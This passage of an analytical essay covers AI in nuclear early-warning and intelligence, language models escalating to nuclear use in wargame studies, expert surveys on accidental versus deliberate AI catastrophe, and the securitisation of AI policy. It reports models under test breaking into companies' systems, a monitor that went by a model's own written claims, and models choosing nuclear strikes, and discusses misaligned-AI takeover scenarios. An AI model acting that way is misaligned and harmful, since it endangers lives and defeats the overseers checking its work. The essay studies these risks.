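American procedure later added more layers. Baum and colleagues describe three conferences through which an alarm has to pass. The first meets automatically, the second assesses the threat, and the third briefs the president. The rate of mistaken launches is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance of getting past each conference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 false alarms a year, that the first conference passes on 5% of them, that the second passes on 1% of what it receives, and that the third ends in a launch 1% of the time:

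20 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one mistaken launch in 10,000 years. Now suppose that all three conferences rely on the same AI summary of the evidence. Once the summary has misled the first conference, it might mislead each of the others half the time:

20 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

That is one every four years. Real procedures are unlikely to be nearly that bad, but the example shows that extra layers add little safety if they all depend on the same source. The report on the Chinese ship had a similar problem. It circulated widely, but its readers were all looking at one chatbot's answer, and someone found the error only by going back to the original intelligence.

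### What AI adds to the danger

Intelligence services made serious mistakes long before AI, as in the case of the *Yinhe*. Chatbots make it quicker to produce a mistake that looks professional. If a model under test broke into a foreign military network, as models broke into companies' systems in 2026, the victims might think a government had attacked them. A false report that a rival was about to complete a superintelligence could also prompt a preventive attack.

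AI can also shorten the time for catching mistakes. Defense One (2026) describes how Maven, a targeting system that American forces used against Iran, speeds up target selection. Admiral Charles Cooper said AI helped his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. During the war, American forces accidentally struck a girls' school. The building had been part of a neighbouring Iranian base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. AI didn't create that error, and American policy still requires people to select every target. But Defense One warns that Maven lets them do so faster than they can check the steps that lead to each target, though it gives no figure for how much checking has suffered.

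People also tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, as the operator did in Uber's test car. They have even less chance to check when time is short. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The threat to nuclear forces is different because AI could be dangerous by working well, or merely by seeming to. A government that fears AI could find its hidden missiles and submarines may keep more weapons ready to launch at short notice. That makes a surprise attack less tempting for its enemies but raises *q*, the chance that a false alarm leads to a launch.

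So far the public evidence is mostly about forces that are easier to find than submarines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that a Chinese firm, Jing'an, claimed to have located more than 100 American warships within days by comparing large amounts of ship and flight data, and to have tracked B-52 bombers. American officials doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate their stealth communications but still found the rise of such companies worrying. Schuler mentions an Iran-linked user who had Claude help build a tool for tracking American naval forces from public information. Neither case shows that anyone can find a submerged submarine. But a government has to plan for what its rival might be able to do, and it may be unable to tell that a claim is false.

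### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated and some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models Rivera's team tested are now several generations old.

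*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer game, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. There were 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an officer acting without orders. Only the leader whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

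In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. After one side took a nuclear action, which could be as little as a signal or a threat, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of an accident. In one of the two accidents, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, but the program turned them into an all-out attack. The accident greatly expanded a nuclear war that a deliberate decision had already started.

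GPT-5.2 escalated far more in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used these weapons in every game and won 75% of its games against the other models. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, the result is a reason to worry about using such models when leaders have to decide quickly.

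The game itself encouraged aggression. In one scenario, a model was told that its opportunity "may not come again". Every game also had a winner, even after nuclear strikes, so using nuclear weapons could be a good strategy under the rules.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, shows how much can depend on small details. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed nation in the last round of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt didn't mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times and counted how often the model launched:

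| The nation's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
| Certain to win anyway | 40% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

Even in English, a small change to the prompt could undo Claude's restraint. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, Claude's launch rate in the game it was certain to win rose from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese and the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. GPT-5.2 launched nearly every time, yet it had been the most cautious of the three models in Payne's games without a deadline. One experiment is not enough to classify any model as aggressive or cautious.

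The questions in the study by Jensen and colleagues are closer to real requests for advice. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, in which real countries seek advice. Eight models answered every version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. On escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

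The 1.9% figure is far lower than Payne's 95%, but Payne counted whole games, in which the models made many decisions. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions for the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance over a whole game would be about 45% (1 − 0.981³¹), so a small tendency can matter a great deal in a long crisis.

The answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so an official who asked again might have got different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The results can't show whether this was prejudice or a fair judgement of North Korea's position.

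### What the simulations show about governments

These results are poor predictions of what human leaders would do. People have been through many nuclear crises since 1945 without using the weapons, while the models in Payne's study used them in almost every game. A model has no city to lose, and Payne suggests that it may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also suggests that people may have been lucky, since eighty years is a short record.

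No government is known to be planning to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. The simulations are more relevant to the advice that models give people. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes American commanders in the Middle East using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. If officers simulated a crisis and saw the enemy escalate nearly every time, they might start preparing for an enemy like that. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and Payne, Touchent and Jensen's group did not measure how human leaders respond to a model's advice. They also tested models older than the leading ones of late 2026.

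### Could AI prevent wars that start by mistake?

AI might also make such wars less likely, because many of the famous near misses came from bad information. Baum and colleagues argue that when a harmless event looks like an attack, as the Norwegian rocket did, only better monitoring can reduce the danger. AI could be good at distinguishing a missile from a research rocket or from the Moon. Better intelligence might also reassure a nervous government that its rival's bombers are still on the ground.

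According to Fortune (2024), the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80% certainty. Such an early warning leaves time for diplomacy. But to judge the system, we would also need to know how often it raises false alarms, because a system that warned of every possible invasion would also have predicted this one.

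AI could check intelligence as well as produce it. A separate system with access to the original evidence might have flagged the claim about the Chinese ship before anyone prepared to board. Its training would need to differ from the first system's, since models with similar training may make the same mistake. It would also need to check the evidence directly, unlike the Anthropic monitor that relied on Mythos 5's written claims.

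Faster analysis could give commanders more time to make the final decision. If AI reduced ten hours of work to a few minutes, they could spend the rest of the time checking the result or contacting the other government. In the war with Iran, however, American forces valued the speed because it let them move before the enemy could react. A nuclear-armed government has a better reason to wait if it trusts its forces to survive an attack. AI that made those forces easier to find would weaken that trust. The same improvement in sensors could therefore prevent some false alarms but leave leaders less time to deal with the others.

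Whether an AI error leads to an attack also depends heavily on ordinary rules about who checks the system's output. The officials stopped the boarding by going back to the original intelligence. According to Schuler, different parts of the American military use different AI systems and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

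## What "main route" means and what expert estimates show

If the boarding of the Chinese ship had led to a war, some people would have blamed the chatbot's mistake and others the commanders' decision, and both would have been right. Many possible AI catastrophes require both a malfunction and a deliberate act. People have to decide how to count these cases before they can say which route is the main one.

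"Main route" can mean at least three things. It can mean the last cause before the harm, in which case a war is deliberate if somebody chose to fire, even if they were misled. It can mean the cause whose removal would prevent the most catastrophes. Or it can mean the cause that is cheapest to reduce, which is what someone with a budget most needs to know.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented only to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that of 100 equally likely catastrophes, 35 need only a malfunction, 25 need only a deliberate act, and 40 need both.

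Removing every malfunction would prevent 75 catastrophes (35 + 40), and removing every deliberate act would prevent 65 (25 + 40). These shares add up to 140% because each of the 40 joint cases counts twice, which is not an error. For example, the inherited disease phenylketonuria damages a child's brain only if the child has a particular genetic defect and also eats an ordinary diet. Changing either the gene or the diet would prevent all of the damage, so each is responsible for 100% of it.

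The shares add up to 100% only if the joint cases are divided between the two causes. An equal split gives malfunctions 55 and deliberate acts 45. A good argument for splitting them equally is that each cause is then credited with the average number of catastrophes that removing it would prevent, whether it is removed first or second. Removing malfunctions prevents 75 catastrophes if they are removed first, but only 35 if deliberate acts have already been removed, and the average is 55. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

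Other rules give different answers. If a deliberate act came last in 30 of the 40 joint cases, as when an AI error persuades a government to attack, counting by the last cause would attribute 55 catastrophes to deliberate acts and 45 to malfunctions. If the same budget could eliminate either 10% of malfunctions or 20% of deliberate acts, it would prevent 7.5 catastrophes if spent on malfunctions and 13 if spent on deliberate acts.

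| Way of counting | Malfunctions | Deliberate acts |
|---|---|---|
| Last cause before the harm | 45 | 55 |
| Catastrophes prevented by removing the cause | 75 | 65 |
| Joint cases split equally | 55 | 45 |
| Catastrophes prevented by one budget | 7.5 | 13 |

The rule for dividing joint cases matters more when there are more of them. With 8 joint cases, deliberate acts would come second even if they got all 8 (33 to 35). With 40 joint cases, deliberate acts would come first if they got more than 25.

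The size of the joint group also depends on definitions. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks*, which summarises Martin's analysis, counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse, whereas the three-question test counts the resulting disaster as an accident. Suppose 15 of the 35 malfunction-only cases began with a reckless release. If the release counts as a deliberate act, those 15 become joint cases, which leaves 20 malfunction-only, 25 deliberate-only and 55 joint cases. Removing malfunctions still prevents 75 catastrophes, but removing deliberate acts now prevents 80, so the ranking reverses even though the catastrophes are the same.

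The example also assumes that a prevented catastrophe isn't replaced by another. If owners used the repaired systems for an attack or a coup in 15 of the 75 cases, fixing malfunctions would prevent 60 catastrophes, fewer than the 65 prevented by removing deliberate acts.

### The survey of August 2020

The most direct attempt to ask experts about routes is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett conducted in August 2020. They contacted 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause, with a sixth option for anything else.

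| Scenario | What happens | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world | Misalignment |
| Influence-seeking | Many AI systems learn by accident to seek influence, then fail catastrophically | Misalignment |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Misalignment |
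| War | People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Deliberate action |
| Misuse | Somebody intentionally misuses AI, outside such a war | Deliberate action |

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three misalignment scenarios.

Much of that total's apparent support for the accident view may come from how the list divides the possibilities. Medians don't add up neatly, so means are more useful for comparing the two routes. The means were 15% to 18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other". This gives roughly 45% for the three misalignment scenarios and roughly 30% for the two involving deliberate action, or about 15% per scenario on each side. People tend to spread probability fairly evenly over the options they see, so a list that divided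 war into disarming strikes, preventive attacks and wars started by false alarms might have put deliberate action ahead.

The scenario about easy-to-measure goals also may not be an accident in the usual sense, because it resembles the slow transfer of decisions to AI systems that counts here as structural risk. Without that scenario, the two routes are about equal.

The definition of war also affects the comparison. A war counted if it would not have been catastrophic without AI and its "proximate cause" was deliberate human action. A nuclear war that began with an AI error would therefore count as war, although better AI might have prevented it. Conversely, a takeover by a system that a government had rushed into use would count as misalignment. The survey doesn't show how many cases involving both causes respondents had in mind, so nobody can use it to work out how many catastrophes removing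 either cause would prevent.

The figure for misuse excluded anything that happened in an AI-related war. This avoids double counting, but it also means that the figure alone leaves out much of what the strategic view is about.

Asking only about existential catastrophes probably lowered the figure for war as well. Most wars would leave survivors who might recover, whereas a permanent takeover by a misaligned AI would count as existential almost by definition.

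Respondents disagreed widely despite the similar medians. Nearly all (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical people were more worried about misalignment. The difference was roughly 15% versus 10%.

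Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for the kind of certainty one has about a fair die. The survey is a good record of what one small community thought in August 2020, before ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026. One of its authors explained in reply to a comment that it asked what had gone wrong, not which interventions would help, so the results don't show which danger is easier to reduce.

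### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Several newer surveys separate some of the routes, but none of those described here asks what share of catastrophes on the scale of a billion deaths would come from accidents and what share from deliberate action by states.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study, and surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

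| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks rank slightly above misalignment, but the margin of error for the weapons figure alone runs from about 15% to 28%. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the two figures come from partly different groups of people. The top category in the table, "dangerous capabilities", doesn't belong to either route because it covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes lone criminals as well as states.

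The threshold for a catastrophe was also much lower than a billion deaths. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy was enough, so a very expensive computer failure could count.

The experts expected precautions to cut the risk from weapons by about 43% and the risk from misalignment by about 47%. The second column doesn't reliably show which danger is easier to reduce, though, because Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the precautions or ask what they would cost. They also warn that the larger risks had more room to fall.

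The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers two sizes of disaster. The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely such an event is by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%. The causes they named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. Since the top two causes include both accidental errors and deliberate attacks, neither route has a clear lead even for these smaller events.

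The same forecasters also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The published results don't break these figures down by route. Some forecasters wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. If they are right, the joint group is very large, and the rule for dividing it matters a lot.

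National security specialists gave different answers depending on the question. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026, of whom 87% had worked for the American government. Misuse by adversaries was among the top three AI threats to American national security for 72% of them, and people gradually ceding agency to AI systems was for 39%. American officials asked about threats to their country are more likely to think of its enemies than of an American first strike or a coup in Washington.

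The 42 specialists who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons most feared a war that started by mistake. In their written answers, they described false warnings, bad data and leaders who trusted AI too much. This is consistent with the ranking of adversaries as the top threat, since a danger can be less common but worse. But a launch after a false warning is also a joint case.

AI safety specialists seem to be moving some of their attention towards deliberate action. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, reports answers from 59 people who attended a private summit on existential risk. Forty-three wanted their field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mainly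 because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

These answers are about where more effort would help, so they reflect which risks are easiest to reduce more than which are most likely. Someone could think misaligned AI is three times as dangerous as a coup and still want the next dollar spent on preventing coups, because far fewer people work on that. One commenter on the survey added that respondents may have interpreted the question differently from one another. Some may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have assumed that areas had to compete for a fixed budget.

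The clearest support for the accident view comes from the answers of AI models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment, and for its most likely main cause. They chose "rogue AI" in 88% of answers and an AI race in 10%, and almost never chose organisational failures or malicious use. But a government that deliberately attacks a rival with a working AI system doesn't fit neatly into any of these four categories. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect training data, including published polls. The answers are therefore better evidence of what people have written about AI than of what AI will do.

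### Why general estimates of doom can't settle the question

The best-known estimates give a single probability of disaster, often called p(doom). Axios lists Elon Musk at about 20%, Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. These numbers don't separate the two routes, so someone who says 10% might mean 9% for accidents and 1% for deliberate action, or the reverse.

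The definition of doom can also favour one route. A 2023 survey of AI researchers included a widely used question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An AI takeover clearly qualifies. A dictator who used AI to rule the world forever would disempower almost everybody, but the dictator is human, so a careful respondent might leave this case out. Most nuclear wars would not qualify.

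Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in that survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey, replies that it is still worth knowing whether most researchers are concerned. Both points seem fair, since the survey can measure concern but can't show what researchers are concerned about.

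When surveys don't specify a route to catastrophe, respondents have different dangers in mind. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts described what they saw as the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One thought the most pressing danger was unethical corporations rather than evil AI. Another thought people worried too much about rogue AI and too little about slow harms such as inequality, fake news and autonomous weapons. Averaging these people's estimates would combine probabilities of very different events.

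The forecasting site Metaculus comes closer to naming a route. In its *Ragnarök Question Series*, 468 forecasters put a 25% chance on an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" being responsible if a global catastrophe occurs. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the question covers any catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment" of AI, so it could include one caused by an obedient weapon, even though "failure-mode" suggests an accident. The series also asks about nuclear war and engineered diseases, either of which might involve AI. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* notes that forecasts like these aren't mutually exclusive, since there could be a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and a biological one in 2060. Subtracting the AI figure from the total therefore doesn't give the share for deliberate action.

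### Who answers, and what they have to go on

Estimates of existential risk depend heavily on who answers the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject. Their median estimate before the talk was about ten times that of the AI researchers.

| Group | Median estimate |
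|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| 241 AI models, 2026 | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | About 50% |

The questions weren't identical. The safety leaders' question didn't mention AI, and one leader was thinking mostly of events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. But the order is what one would expect if people who worry more about AI are more likely to join the AI safety field or go to a talk about AI.

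Refusals to take part may also skew the results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high.

The same bias can affect the comparison between routes. In 2020, people's fields slightly predicted which scenarios they feared, so inviting more diplomats and fewer programmers would probably have raised the figures for war. One commenter on the 2026 summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos about AI-enabled takeovers by humans, and that the survey then found agreement on that subject. An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller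 than the commenter suggested, because attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent and many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them.

Even a perfectly representative group would have very little evidence to work from. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from records of many fires, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe by either route, so there is no base rate, the frequency of past cases from which a forecaster would normally start. We can learn something about deliberate action from coups and nuclear crises, and something about malfunctions from industrial accidents and the break-ins of 2026. But nobody knows how to convert the numbers of past coups and break-ins into probabilities that can be compared. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment and the centralisation of power, which have no historical record, than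 about risks with such a record, such as cybercrime.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. Forecasters with good records may guess better, but they earned those records mostly on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years.

A better survey could make the guesses comparable. It would fix the size of the catastrophe, specify whether a reckless release counts as a deliberate act, and ask each person for three probabilities: that the catastrophe needs only a malfunction, only a deliberate act, or both. Readers could then work out how many catastrophes removing each cause would prevent, or divide the joint cases between the two causes by whatever rule they preferred. To find out which danger is cheaper to reduce, the researchers would also have to ask how far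 a given sum of money could reduce each one.

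## How a national security framing changes behaviour

People who work on national security tend to associate the dangers of AI with adversaries, while AI safety researchers think more often of misalignment. The framing also affects policy, because a government that presents AI as a national security matter can do things it would struggle to justify if it treated AI as just another industry. Political scientists call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Critics fear it will speed up a dangerous race, but supporters hope it will give governments the money and powers to prevent a disaster.

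### Who declares a threat, and to whom

Scholars in Copenhagen developed the theory of securitisation from the late 1980s. They started from the idea that some statements are actions as well as descriptions. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the examples of placing a bet and naming a ship. Similarly, a president who calls something a threat to the nation's survival is asking for permission to act outside normal politics, perhaps in secret or without following the usual procedures.

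The request works only if the right people accept it. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory, gives the example of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair never won over the public, but Parliament gave him the permission he needed by voting for the war. The theory doesn't assume that a declared threat is imaginary. Its main weakness is that researchers have no agreed way to tell when an audience has accepted a declaration, so they often can't show that the declaration, rather than events, caused a policy.

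*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examined 25 American statements about AI from government, technical experts and the press. Some named an enemy and called for urgent action, while others described dangers with no particular enemy and called for steady precautions. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Of the labels the paper assigned to passages in that report, about 11% concerned militarisation and 3% regulation, compared with about 2% and 20% for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The defence commission's report and the White House order had different purposes, so some contrast was likely. Still, officials can evidently treat AI as a security issue without talking mainly about rivals.

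Speakers also differ over what needs protecting. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories were concerned for humanity as a whole, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to protect the "free world" from China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite research finding that earlier attempts to unite the great powers against a danger to all humanity failed mainly because each power put its own security first.

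Framing AI as a matter of national survival can justify far-reaching measures if people accept it. An official commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models. But many useful rules don't need this framing. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this normal politics, since drug companies and aircraft makers face similar requirements.

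### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described two "frames" for deciding what to do about advanced AI in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. People in the caution frame worry mainly about how AI is developed, and want to avoid haste, build trust between the major powers and leave time for safety research. People in the competition frame worry mainly about who develops it first, and may want to speed up a country or company they trust.

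Someone who expects most of the danger to come from governments can have good reason to favour caution, so it is a mistake to match caution with the accident view and competition with the strategic view. Karnofsky wants caution to avoid two outcomes. The worst is misaligned AI, and the next worst is a scramble between powers that all have extremely advanced technology, which could end in war or in one regime's permanent rule.

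Karnofsky took both frames seriously, but expected people to overrate competition. He thought people get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about helping everyone avoid disaster, and that they are too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured laboratory can also be lucrative. Misaligned AI is abstract and sounds like science fiction, while falling behind a frightening rival is easy to imagine. These are good reasons to distrust the popularity of the competition frame, but they don't show that the frame is wrong. For example, an investor whose motive for wanting an American company to win is money may still be right that it matters who wins.

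Warnings about AI can backfire. Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* describes someone who tries to explain that AI will be very powerful and that rushing to build it is dangerous. The listener grasps the point about power first and tries to make sure the right country builds it. Karnofsky worried most about national security officials, whom he saw as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. He wrote that he had seen this happen several times, but he gave no examples. One example comes from the history of the atomic bomb, when the physicist Leo Szilard was so afraid of a German bomb that he helped write the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein, that led to the American project.

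The choice between the caution and competition frames depends partly on how hard alignment is. People who think it will take a very long time usually favour caution. Those who think it will be easy often favour competition, because they expect whoever builds advanced AI first to be able to use it. Karnofsky thought that knowing how hard alignment is would make the choice clearer but not settle it, since people would still disagree about how fast AI will improve and which governments would use it well. Experts also disagreed widely about the risk. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others above 95%.

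Evidence that alignment is very hard would affect the decision to race more than evidence that it is easy. It hardly matters who builds the winning system if nobody can control it, while governments could still fight over obedient AI if alignment is easy. But even a cautious person might want to hurry now to gain a lead and use it to work on safety later. Karnofsky acknowledges this possibility, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on it.

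### How the framing could raise the risk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were concerned that both an AI race and talk of one could lead people to cut corners on safety and governance, and make conflict more likely. Talk alone could do this because governments act on what they believe about their rivals, so a government that wrongly thinks a hated rival is close behind has the same reason to skip precautions as one that is right.

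Talk of an AI arms race is also useful to companies that want fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI firms use national security rhetoric strategically, and that the supposed race has become a central argument for limiting regulation.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the same reasoning is weakening safety standards for military AI. They focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. They take Chauncey Starr as their example, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought engineers should measure a risk and society should decide how much to accept. He developed these ideas during a real nuclear arms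 race, which suggests that rivalry doesn't have to lower standards.

Engineers still use numerical targets for equipment that people's lives depend on. The strictest of four standard levels allows a safety system to fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed, while the loosest allows one failure in ten. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies' safety frameworks contain nothing comparable. A company might promise that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how unlikely such an event has to be. They also warn that hurried adoption could leave the United States more exposed to China, because an adversary could tamper with a commercial model before the armed forces start using it.

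Khlaaf and West make a stronger case that clear thresholds are missing than that talk of an AI race removed them. General-purpose models would be hard to hold to such thresholds anyway, because nobody can list everything people will use them for. But the Pentagon has been in a hurry. It replaced its task force for assessing generative AI with a unit for rapid experimentation, although the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

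Secrecy makes poor standards harder to notice. Companies hide how they build their models and armed forces hide how they use those models, so an outsider may see neither. Four people had to talk to CNN before the public learned that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Disclosure also helps other developers. Anthropic searched its records for break-ins after OpenAI disclosed its own break-ins, and it might not have done so if OpenAI's tests had been classified.

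Nuclear history suggests that secrecy can also hinder cooperation between rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, looks at American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with Russia and China. For complicated devices, sharing required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Similarly, a government that classifies its alignment research could want a rival's AI to be safer but be unable to explain how to make it safer without revealing its own designs.

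Rivals may also see preparations as a threat. Suppose the United States surrounds a data centre with air defences to protect it from sabotage. Chinese planners, who can't see what is inside, might conclude that the Americans are about to finish a decisive weapon. Even an offer to cooperate can look hostile. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

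### How the framing could lower the risk

In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers argue that security officials should pay attention to AI catastrophes as they would to any other grave threat to the country. Their case has little to do with winning an AI race. Many of their examples are accidents, such as a financial collapse caused by AI trading or an unintended exchange of weapons by automated command systems. They recommend better testing of models, closer study of AI in dangerous settings such as nuclear command, and plans to help the United States withstand a disaster that starts abroad.

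Drexel and Withers also think that AI catastrophes are especially likely to begin in China, because its government is pushing AI development, has handled past crises badly and censors news of accidents. The known break-ins of 2026 all involved American companies' models, though a Chinese company might never have disclosed a similar failure. The break-ins still suggest that American officials should look for accidents at home as well as abroad.

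A security framing can bring in money and skills that an ordinary regulator lacks. Defence ministries have large budgets, and intelligence agencies can warn a laboratory that foreign hackers are inside its network. These agencies may also be able to find out whether a rival is ahead, which could calm a race as easily as intensify it.

Protecting model weights is perhaps the clearest benefit. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that if the American government made laboratories guard their weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal. A measure motivated by rivalry would therefore protect other countries too. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, includes weight security in a larger plan. According to Hatz's summary, the plan aims to deter rivals from seeking AI dominance,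 make the United States more competitive, and keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors through secure chips, secure weights and technical safeguards against misuse.

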